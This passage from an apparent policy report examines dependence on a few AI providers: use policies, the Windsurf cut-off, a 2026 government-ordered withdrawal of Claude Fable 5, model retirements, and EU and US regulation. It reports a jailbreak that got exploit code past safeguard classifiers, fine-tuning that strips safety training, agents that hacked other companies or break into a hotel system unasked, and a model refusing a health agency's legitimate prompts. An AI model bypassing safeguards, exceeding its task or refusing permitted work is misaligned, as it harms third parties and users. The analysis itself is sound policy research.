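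After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Dropping them goes further than the designation requires, but one rule for the whole company may be cheaper than separate systems for military and civilian work. For the same reason, a software company that uses two providers' models might apply the stricter provider's policy to all its products rather than track which customers use which model.

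### How a provider's statement becomes a default

Klyman distinguishes acceptable use policies, which restrict users, from model behaviour policies, which determine what the model will do. Providers often derive their training goals from their contract terms. Meta's technical report on Llama 2 lists unqualified medical, financial and legal advice among the risks that training should reduce, and the model's licence also restricts such advice. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 for needless refusals, it used its acceptable use policy to define which requests were unsafe. A clause written for customers can therefore affect the model's answers even when nobody enforces the contract.

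Anthropic and OpenAI also publish long documents describing how their models should behave, called a constitution at Anthropic and the Model Spec at OpenAI. A provider can use such a document to write training examples and to reward answers that follow it. After enough training, the model tends to behave as described without seeing the document.

Both documents separate behaviours that customers can change from those they can't. Under Claude's constitution, for instance, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and generally not volunteer its own opinions. A company with a debating app can instruct Claude to argue one side instead, but no customer can instruct it to help make a biological weapon.

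Customers rarely think of every behaviour they could change. A travel agency's instructions to its assistant, for example, might cover bookings and refunds but not whether it is wrong to holiday in a dictatorship. If a traveller asks about that, the answer depends largely on the provider's training. Other agencies' assistants built on the same model will probably give similar answers, which the agencies did not choose and few will know about.

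A provider's defaults can also hinder legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and Lin found no evidence that the CDC was unhappy with the result. A small clinic with the same problem would presumably wait longer for help or get none.

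### Political defaults in derivative models

A developer that has a model's weights can try to remove a default behavior with further training. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Perplexity said that experts had identified about 300 such subjects and that it had trained the model on about 40,000 prompts. It reported that, in its own tests, the censorship was gone and the model reasoned as well as before.

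R1 1776 shows that a capable company can deliberately remove a political default, but not what happens to such a default when a developer fine-tunes a model for something else. A refusal to discuss Taiwan might weaken along with the model's other refusals. A slanted answer would probably last longer, since training that rewards answering doesn't penalise the slant. Researchers could check this by asking a base model and its derivatives the same political questions in several languages, because answers can vary by language, as Kimi K2 Thinking's did.

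### Do models make people write and think alike?

If defaults act as norms, people who use the same model should become more alike in some ways. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had people write argumentative essays without help, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 OpenAI trained further on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those written without help, while GPT-3 had no significant effect. The extra similarity therefore seems to come from the further training, in which the provider decides what a good answer looks like.

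*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about topics such as food and festivals, with or without suggestions from a model. The suggestions moved the Indians' writing towards American styles and saved the Americans more time than the Indians.

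Language models can also shift users' opinions. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had about 1,500 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. Participants who received suggestions from a model the researchers had set up to favour one side were more likely to argue for that side in the post and to agree with it in a survey afterwards. The experiment shows that a model's slant can influence users. It doesn't measure how much slant commercial models have, because a model instructed to argue for one side differs from one trained to be balanced.

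All three studies used models that are now old and measured people's writing or opinions over a short period. They compared people with and without a model's help, or people using differently slanted versions of one model, but none compared a population that uses one provider's model with a population that uses five. If rival models have much the same defaults, dividing the market among more providers would do little to restore variety.

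### How far training shapes character

A provider may have less control over defaults than its published statement suggests. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside the company's models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

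This is a general observation in a statement of research priorities rather than the result of one experiment. But the people who made it can examine both the training and the model, and it doesn't flatter their employer. It also agrees with the fine-tuning experiments in which a trained behaviour disappeared after unrelated training. Even if Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed in ordinary conversations about politics, Claude might not be even-handed when writing a briefing for a lobbyist or working for hours as an agent.

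Weak generalisation limits a provider's ability to set norms deliberately, but it needn't make products more varied. If the training fails in some context, Claude will still behave in much the same way for every customer in that context. Customers would then share a default that nobody chose, and they wouldn't learn about it from reading the constitution.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most direct access to its Claude 3 models for Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool. Zeff (2025) reported the decision in the TechCrunch article *Windsurf says Anthropic is limiting its direct access to Claude AI models*. Windsurf's chief executive complained of getting less than five days' notice. The company could still buy some access to Claude through other companies that hosted the models, but not enough for all its users.

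News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to use it for customers it expected to keep. Both reasons are plausible, and neither concerns safety. OpenAI's purchase fell through that July. Cognition, another coding company, then bought Windsurf and announced that Windsurf users had full access to Claude again.

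Windsurf lost access largely because of who might own it, even though it hadn't broken a use restriction. A customer can't fix that by writing better instructions or adding safeguards. The incident gave other companies a reason to keep a second provider ready, and perhaps to avoid deals with their provider's rivals. That reason is stronger now that the leading providers sell their own coding agents and compete with many of the companies they supply.

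Still, Windsurf had alternatives. It promoted Google's Gemini to its users and kept its product running. A sudden cut-off would be more dangerous for a medical product that took months to test on one model. A provider may also be forced to stop supplying customers, as when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

### What a few disputes can prove

The Pentagon dispute shows that a leading provider cannot always impose its terms, and the Windsurf case shows that a paying customer cannot always rely on continued supply. Neither case shows how often this happens. Both also involve Anthropic, and OpenAI or Google might have acted differently.

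The customers in these cases are also unusual. The Pentagon can declare a supplier a security risk, which ordinary customers cannot do, and a multibillion-dollar takeover made Windsurf's problem newsworthy. News reports and lawsuits probably miss most of the influence of contract terms, because they record only the customers who resisted. A small company that reads an acceptable use policy and quietly abandons a product goes unreported.

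Better evidence would come from providers' records of how many customers they warned, cut off or exempted, and under which rules. Researchers could also survey downstream developers about what they changed because of a provider's policy, and whether they first considered switching providers.

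## Cases of a widely used model being withdrawn or changed

Windsurf lost most of its direct access to Claude because of who might buy the company. A provider can also withdraw or change a model for all customers at once, including those who have broken no rules and have no dispute. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of a US government order.

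### The June 2026 withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. The table combines times from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) with dates from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

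| Date (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got around Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| June 12, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
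| June 12, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order |
| June 12, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

The government used export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive technology. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that, by several accounts, this was the first such measure aimed at particular AI models rather than at chips. The order barred all foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, including many of Anthropic's own staff, from both models. Americans could legally have kept using them, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer.

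### How serious was the flaw?

Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the reported jailbreak was essentially a request to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Fable 5 identified several security flaws and, in one case, also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic left out the exploit code in its June 12 statement but included it in its fuller account on June 30.

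Anthropic says less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios the researchers had asked the kind of question any defender would ask.

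Officials were worried about the capabilities of the model underneath the safeguards. One told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. On this view, it matters little that a weaker model could find the same flaws, because a better jailbreak of that model would not unlock Mythos-level skills. Another source said the government would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort".

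Amazon's report seems to have shown only routine defensive work, so the case for the order depends on what else the technique might have made possible. Officials had about a day to judge that. Anthropic later found no sign that the technique gave access to any hacking ability unique to Mythos.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

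Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It presents these as its own commitments, so it isn't clear which ones the government demanded.

Anthropic is drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Under the draft, a jailbreak's severity depends on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could discover the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on added capability. In June, there was no agreed scale for either side to appeal to.

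### What happened to customers

GitHub suspended Fable 5 in every version of its coding assistant, Copilot, on the day of the order (GitHub, 2026). Amazon's cloud service revoked access to both models for all users in all regions, according to a copy of its notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). A year earlier, Windsurf was able to buy some access to Claude from other companies that hosted it, but that wouldn't have helped here because Anthropic asked the hosts to cut off access too. An order to one firm therefore affected every product built on the two models, whichever company sold the access.

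The harm to customers is much less well documented. Anthropic has over 300,000 business customers, according to Birchall (2026) in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, but that figure doesn't show how many were using Fable 5. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports British MP Al Carns's claim that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had lost access, but names no hospital and describes no disrupted treatment.

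Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers could presumably go back to what they had used before. An order covering a model that companies had relied on for a year would probably have done far more damage.

Even a planned switch can go wrong. Kondratiuk (2026), in *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night*, describes moving an important workflow to a backup model the next day. The prompts needed restructuring, and the backup used a different format for calling other software. Some of the work failed without an error message. This is one person's experience, but a silent failure could do more harm than an outage because nobody knows to step in.

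### A kill switch or a recall?

People who call the June order a "kill switch" stress that customers lost a working tool without notice or appeal, over something they had no part in. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) calls the threat to European autonomy a "tangible reality" and urges every organisation to keep its risk assessments current. Stan's *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (2026) reports that about 100 security leaders demanded that the government reverse the ban, arguing that it disarmed defenders while the Chinese model GLM-5.2 filled the gap.

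The same events can also be described as a successful product recall. Anthropic shut off Fable 5, which it says served hundreds of millions of people, less than five hours after receiving the order. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return the model to general release, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. Unlike the owners of a recalled car, who have to bring it in, customers did not have to do anything to stop using Fable 5 or to get the repaired version. If a thousand companies had each run their own model with the same flaw, the government would have had to find them all before ordering them to shut it off.

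That advantage of concentrated supply depends on somebody using the power well. Anthropic objected that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading provider could release a new model. It supports letting the government block unsafe releases, provided that the law sets out a transparent process based on technical facts. The June order also shut out Americans, whom the government hadn't meant to exclude. A recall that can only switch a model off for everyone is poorly suited to a risk posed by some users.

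Concentration also makes a recall more disruptive. If a provider found a dangerous flaw in a model that half the country's hospitals used to sort urgent cases, it could switch the model off within hours, but doing so might harm more patients than the flaw would. Officials might then tolerate a flaw for which they would have withdrawn a less widely used model. The threat of a recall is more credible when customers have a tested backup, so preparing for outages also makes it easier to remove an unsafe model.

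### Outages and updates

Accidental outages are far more common than ordered ones. On July 16, 2026, Copilot users got errors from Fable 5 for about four and a half hours. On average 1.4% of requests failed, with a peak of 30.85%. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) attributes the problem to the upstream provider. GitHub could do little except wait for the provider to fix it, but its users could avoid the errors by choosing another model, which they could not have done in a product that offers only one.

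A model can remain available but behave differently after an update. The classifier that Anthropic added in July also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging. A software company that had tested Fable 5 in June would have found it somewhat less helpful in July, despite changing nothing itself. The update would barely have affected the travel agency's chatbot, since few travellers ask it to debug code. Anthropic decided how many false alarms were acceptable across all these customers, although the false alarms mainly affected programmers.

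Anthropic announced this change, but other changes are harder to notice. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a hosted model's answers can drift substantially over time. It adds that an intermediary may not be serving the model it advertises.

### Retired models and lost experiments

Providers eventually retire old models, partly because keeping more models available costs more. Dong and colleagues measured the effect on research. They had a language model extract the name of every AI model used in 74,029 papers on language technology published from 2018 to June 2026, then looked up when the three main closed providers had retired each version. In a manual check of 100 papers, the extraction was about 95% accurate.

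Of these papers, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, including nearly half of all papers published since 2023. OpenAI's models appeared in 95% of the 20,575, Google's in 23% and Anthropic's in 16%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because some papers used models from more than one company. They also cover years when OpenAI had few serious rivals, so they are a poor guide to its share of research today.

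| Papers using a closed model from the three providers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use at least one version that the provider has since deprecated (marked for retirement) | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| Use at least one version that the provider has shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Use only versions that the provider has shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

Researchers can no longer repeat the closed-model experiments in the 1,348 papers through an official service. Many of those papers also tested models that still run, which makes the 34.3% less alarming. But the true figures could be higher, since only 14% of mentions included the exact model version. Dong and colleagues also cite a study in which none of 85 papers that relied on OpenAI's models could be fully reproduced, partly because models had been retired.

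A company normally replaces a model it retires, but published papers about the old model stay as they are. Much of the independent evidence about how models fail therefore concerns versions that customers can no longer buy. A hospital that chose a model because of published safety tests can't assume the results apply to the replacement, and outside researchers may need a year to test the replacement as thoroughly.

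### How companies spread the risk

Executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and ChapsVision told Reuters that they already combine American, Chinese and European models (Marchandon, *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*). For ChapsVision, a French data analytics company, independence means having a credible alternative ready if a key service disappears. But a company can use several models for different jobs and still have no backup for any of them. Renault lists DeepSeek among its suppliers but says it doesn't yet use it in a meaningful way.

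Other companies accept the risk. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, which Birchall cites, 43% said that cost and performance outweighed concerns about depending on foreign technology. Accepting the risk can be sensible. If the travel agency's chatbot goes down for a day, its staff can answer the phone, and a second supplier might cost more than the lost bookings.

Two providers in one country may also be vulnerable to the same government. While Anthropic's models were under export controls, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). OpenAI's older models remained available. The French council points out that an American provider can still switch off its service even when it runs from a European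 data centre.

The advisory firm Gartner recommends that companies choose their own backups according to the risk of each task, rather than rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to an older Claude model. A travel chatbot could reasonably switch at once, but a tool that checks drug doses should probably stop and pass its cases to a pharmacist until somebody has tested the replacement.

### A fallback plan for a bank

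*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) proposes a way for banks to choose a backup model. Hudson works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, but this research proposal doesn't describe the bank's own arrangements. The method combines results from 452 public tests of 288 models into scores for different kinds of banking work. Models gain points by beating others on the same test, as in the Elo rating system for chess. Hudson then rescales the scores to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

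The bank looks for the highest-scoring model from a different provider and treats the difference in scores as the cost of switching. A loss of 2 points may be tolerable where a loss of 10 isn't. Hudson's score for loans and deposits is the average of two skills, judging quality and checking compliance with rules. Here is an invented example for a bank that uses Model A to review loan applications:

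| Model | Provider | Judging quality | Checking compliance | Average | Change from Model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (in use) | P | 70 | 68 | 69 | |
| B | P | 69 | 67 | 68 | −1 |
| C | Q | 74 | 60 | 67 | −2 |
| D | R | 65 | 66 | 65.5 | −3.5 |
| E | S | 60 | 58 | 59 | −10 |

Model B is the closest match but would become unavailable along with Model A if Provider P went offline. Model C has the next-best average, but it drops 8 points on compliance checking, where a mistake could break the law. Hudson warns that averages can hide such drops and recommends minimum scores for critical skills. If the bank won't accept a drop of more than 3 points in compliance, it should choose Model D.

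The scores can't tell the bank what the switch would cost in money. For that it needs its own test. Suppose it runs both models on 10,000 old applications, and Model A gets 100 wrong while Model D gets 160 wrong. At 5,000 applications a day, Model D would make

5,000 × (0.016 − 0.010) = 30

extra mistakes a day. If each costs $200 to find and correct, switching costs $6,000 a day. If stopping the service altogether would cost $100,000 a day, the backup saves $94,000 for each day that Model A is down. With ten such days a year, it would be worth up to $940,000 a year to keep Model D ready. One undetected mistake that leads to a lawsuit could upset this calculation.

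The public scores are rough. Many come from the providers themselves, and few public tests cover financial regulation. Hudson notes that an established model's score typically moves by less than 2 points when new data arrive, so Model C's 2-point loss is barely distinguishable from no loss. Any backup would also need its own security, legal and risk reviews, which the bank has to finish before an outage because they take too long to do during one.

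### Testing a backup's safety

A backup model can perform a task well but still be less safe than the original. It may refuse different requests, handle the old system prompt badly or be much easier to hijack, as the DeepSeek model was in CAISI's 2025 tests. Research on correlated failure suggests that the backup may also share the original's errors, which would make it more useful for keeping a service running than for checking answers.

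Safeguards can differ between two models from the same provider. GitHub told Copilot customers that Anthropic would keep prompts and answers from Fable 5 for up to 30 days so that its classifiers could detect misuse, but would keep none from the other Claude models in Copilot. A company that fell back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in June therefore had more privacy but less monitoring for misuse.

The bank should test Model D with the same harmful requests, unusual but legitimate requests and hijacking attempts that it used for Model A. It should also test the complete product, including the software the model calls on, since that is where Kondratiuk's backup failed. It needs to repeat these tests whenever either provider updates its model.

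### Copies that nobody can withdraw

A company can avoid a sudden withdrawal by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. Dong and colleagues point out that nobody can retire such a copy, block it by country or alter it remotely. The French telecoms company Orange compares running a Chinese model on European machines to buying a painting in China and bringing it home.

For the same reason, the developer can't recall a faulty copy. If Moonshot found a dangerous flaw in Kimi K2.7, it could publish a corrected version, but each company would have to hear about it, install it and test it again. Developers of derivative models would have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new version or find a patch that works on the old one. Some never would, and an attacker who benefits from the flaw would keep the old files. When Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards, the change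 reached its customers without their having to do anything. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 had found the same software flaws, but no similar order could have removed the copies already downloaded.

A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can withdraw the service, but its customers can move to another host with the same weights, which is much easier than changing models. A host can also install a corrected version for all its customers. A bank could use a hosted model every day and keep a downloaded one for emergencies, but it would have to follow security news about the downloaded model and install any fixes itself.

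## Laws and oversight arrangements, and where in the chain they act

A government can impose duties on the model provider, regulate the finished product, or try to change how much the market depends on a few suppliers. Rules for providers won't stop a travel agency's chatbot from quoting a fare from an out-of-date database, because the provider never sees the database. But the provider can test once, on behalf of all its customers, whether the model could break into a hotel's computers, which the agency can't easily find out itself. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that companies have already downloaded, so a government that wants to stop a flaw from spreading through those copies has to act before release or regulate the companies that use them.

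### What the EU requires of providers

The European Union's AI Act regulates providers directly and calls their foundation models "general-purpose AI models". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that much computation.

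The European Commission's *Article 53* currently requires every provider of a foundation model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform downstream developers about the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

The authorities are entitled to more information than downstream developers are, and can ask for the results of the provider's tests. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum that downstream developers must receive. The FAQ summarises this as the model's intended tasks and acceptable use policy, its technical specifications, instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of its data. The travel agency would learn the format of the model's answers, but the summary doesn't mention how often the model complied with harmful requests or how well its refusals survive fine-tuning. A provider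 may still have to disclose such results, because the Act also requires enough information for "a good understanding" of the model's limitations, though the provider can withhold trade secrets.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers risks that come from highly capable models, could significantly affect the EU market, and can be "propagated at scale across the value chain". This is close to the worry that a fault in one base model will spread to every product built on it.

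The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to be classed as having systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model doesn't belong in this category. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

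Training compute is a proxy for capability, and says little about how many products depend on a model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training data. A model with 10 billion parameters would therefore reach the threshold only after

10²⁵ / (6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens

or about 170 trillion. Models smaller than that made up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted, so most of those downloads presumably fall outside the stricter rules.

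Many of these small models are also exempt from the duty to inform downstream developers. The exemption applies if the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and information on its use. It does not apply to models with systemic risk. An exempt provider still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

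A company that fine-tunes a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", according to the Commission guidelines quoted by PYMNTS. In practice, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose the travel agency fine-tunes a model with 7 billion parameters on its ten thousand emails, each 300 tokens long, and goes through them three times. That makes 9 million tokens, so the training takes about

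6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Even if the original model had only just reached 10²³ FLOP, the agency would need almost 90,000 times as much compute to become a provider.

Compute is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning changes a model's safety. In the experiment by Hsiung and colleagues, fine-tuning on a hundred harmless questions was enough to undo most of the safety training. A developer who deliberately removed a powerful model's refusals could arguably change its systemic risk while using far less compute than the threshold. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, so a court might treat such a case more strictly.

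A fine-tuner that crosses the threshold normally has to document only its own changes. But if the original model has systemic risk, the fine-tuner takes on all the extra duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The high threshold spares thousands of small companies a lot of paperwork, but it also means the provider rules barely apply to the stage where a model often loses its safeguards.

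### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now test a model, restrict access to it, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

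The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for providers, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, did not say which companies received them (interview in Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

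In September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies, according to a Euronews story described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches. One likely difficulty is whether its duties for models on the EU market cover a model that a company is still testing. None of these accounts reports an actual fine or recall.

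Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began. Concentration makes this kind of enforcement easier, because a team that size might examine a handful of leading providers in some depth but couldn't do the same for hundreds.

Downstream developers can also report a provider that breaks the rules. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets the travel agency complain if, for example, its provider withholds required documentation. The agency must identify itself, although the Commission promises to keep the complaint confidential. A small company might well hesitate to accuse a supplier it can't replace. The channel also covers only breaches of the provider duties, so it would have been little use to a company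 that, like Windsurf, complained about losing access.

### Model cards and a proposed safety card

A company that downloads an exempt model has to rely largely on its model card, the description that accompanies it on Hugging Face. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models. Almost all had a card and 425 had an explicit licence, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Popular models weren't better documented than less popular ones.

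Chae and colleagues also searched the cards for words related to different risks, and found words about information security in 288 cards and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in 256. But both word lists include forms of "capabilities", so a card that only mentioned a model's coding capabilities would count towards both totals. The cards probably contain less about these risks than the totals suggest, which strengthens the case for better cards.

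Their proposed safety card asks for facts that a downstream developer would struggle to discover by testing the model.

| Part of the safety card | What the model's developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Heritage | The base model, and any other model that generated training data or scored answers |
| Safety training | Which methods the developer used, and whether the feedback came from people or from another model |
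| Observed behaviour | How the model responded to direct harmful requests, rewordings, role play, long conversations and jailbreaks, and how the developer tested this |
| Ease of removing safeguards | The least effort that was enough to bypass them |
| Derivatives | A warning that the results apply only to this release, and that fine-tuned versions need new tests |

The heritage part might have explained why a Google model and a Writer model made almost identical mistakes. It would also help developers avoid training a model on the output of another built on the same base, which can spread hidden traits.

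Chae and colleagues propose a matching change to licences, in which a modified Apache licence would include the use policy. Common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 grant such broad rights that a separate use policy may not bind anyone, and American courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Even with the modified licence, a provider would have trouble spotting violations on other people's machines.

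One objection is that compulsory disclosures often don't work. Consumers rarely benefit much from privacy notices, for example. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards are for technically capable developers. That may be true of a software company, but a travel agency with one programmer could easily skip a form this long. Developers would also be reporting on themselves, and they could answer "unknown" to some of the questions. Independent audits or checks by Hugging Face could help. Chae and colleagues leave open how to measure whether better documentation reduces misuse.

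### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can learn from documents only what the provider chose to write down. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

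In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

This kind of oversight is practical partly because there are few leading providers. Anthropic and OpenAI receive most enterprise API spending, so evaluators placed at these two companies can examine the models that account for most of it. If fifty providers shared that spending, placing six evaluators at each would take 300 people with scarce skills.

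The comparison with banks makes these arrangements look stronger than they are, because a bank can't choose its examiner or end the examination, while Anthropic and OpenAI entered these arrangements voluntarily. METR works inside both companies, which could help it spot differences between them, but its methods may miss the same problems at both. Even an excellent evaluator at the provider doesn't see the travel agency's booking database or a copy of Qwen that someone fine-tuned at home.

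### Rules for the finished product

Product rules can cover those cases because they apply to the company that assembles the parts. The EU's strictest product rules are for "high-risk" systems, but they have been delayed until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The EU is enforcing its rules for models more than a year before its main rules for what companies build with them.

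Some product rules already apply. Since August 2026, the EU has required chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI. The agency's customers would know they are talking to a machine, but not necessarily which model is behind it. Since December 2, the EU has also banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, a harm that market incentives do little to prevent.

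Who enforces these rules depends on whether the same company made the model and the product. If it did, the AI Office is solely responsible for supervising the product, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. National authorities supervise most other products. The AI Office would therefore supervise OpenAI's own chatbot, while a national authority would supervise the travel agency's chatbot, which is built on the same model. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for this work.

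Existing laws can also cover AI products without new rules. In their Brookings paper, Vipra and Korinek argue that the same rules on liability, professional licensing and discrimination should apply whether a person or an AI system does the work. For example, a bank whose staff may not discriminate when assessing loans couldn't use a model that discriminates either. Vipra and Korinek acknowledge that this approach may reduce the use of AI in some sectors. It may also leave a small company responsible for a fault in the base model that it had no means of finding.

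### Liability and the American bills

Liability law can move some of that responsibility back to the provider. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which was law as of December 4. The SAFE AI Act, which is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

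Suppose the travel agency deploys an agent to find cheap rooms, and the agent breaks into a hotel's booking system without being asked. Under this approach, the hotel could seek compensation from the model's developer, even if the two had no contract. The approach less clearly covers an invented refund rule that harms the agency's own customer. The hardest cases would involve fine-tuning. If the agency's training had weakened the model's safeguards, a court might have to decide whether the model that caused the harm counted as the developer's or the agency's.

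The draft targets harm to outsiders, the case in which new liability can raise investment in safety in Tsoy's model. But liability is a weaker deterrent for a small provider that would go bankrupt before paying a large claim. Liability could also discourage companies from releasing open weights, since they can't control what others do with the weights.

The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would address the weakness of the voluntary arrangements. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and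 none would override stronger state laws.

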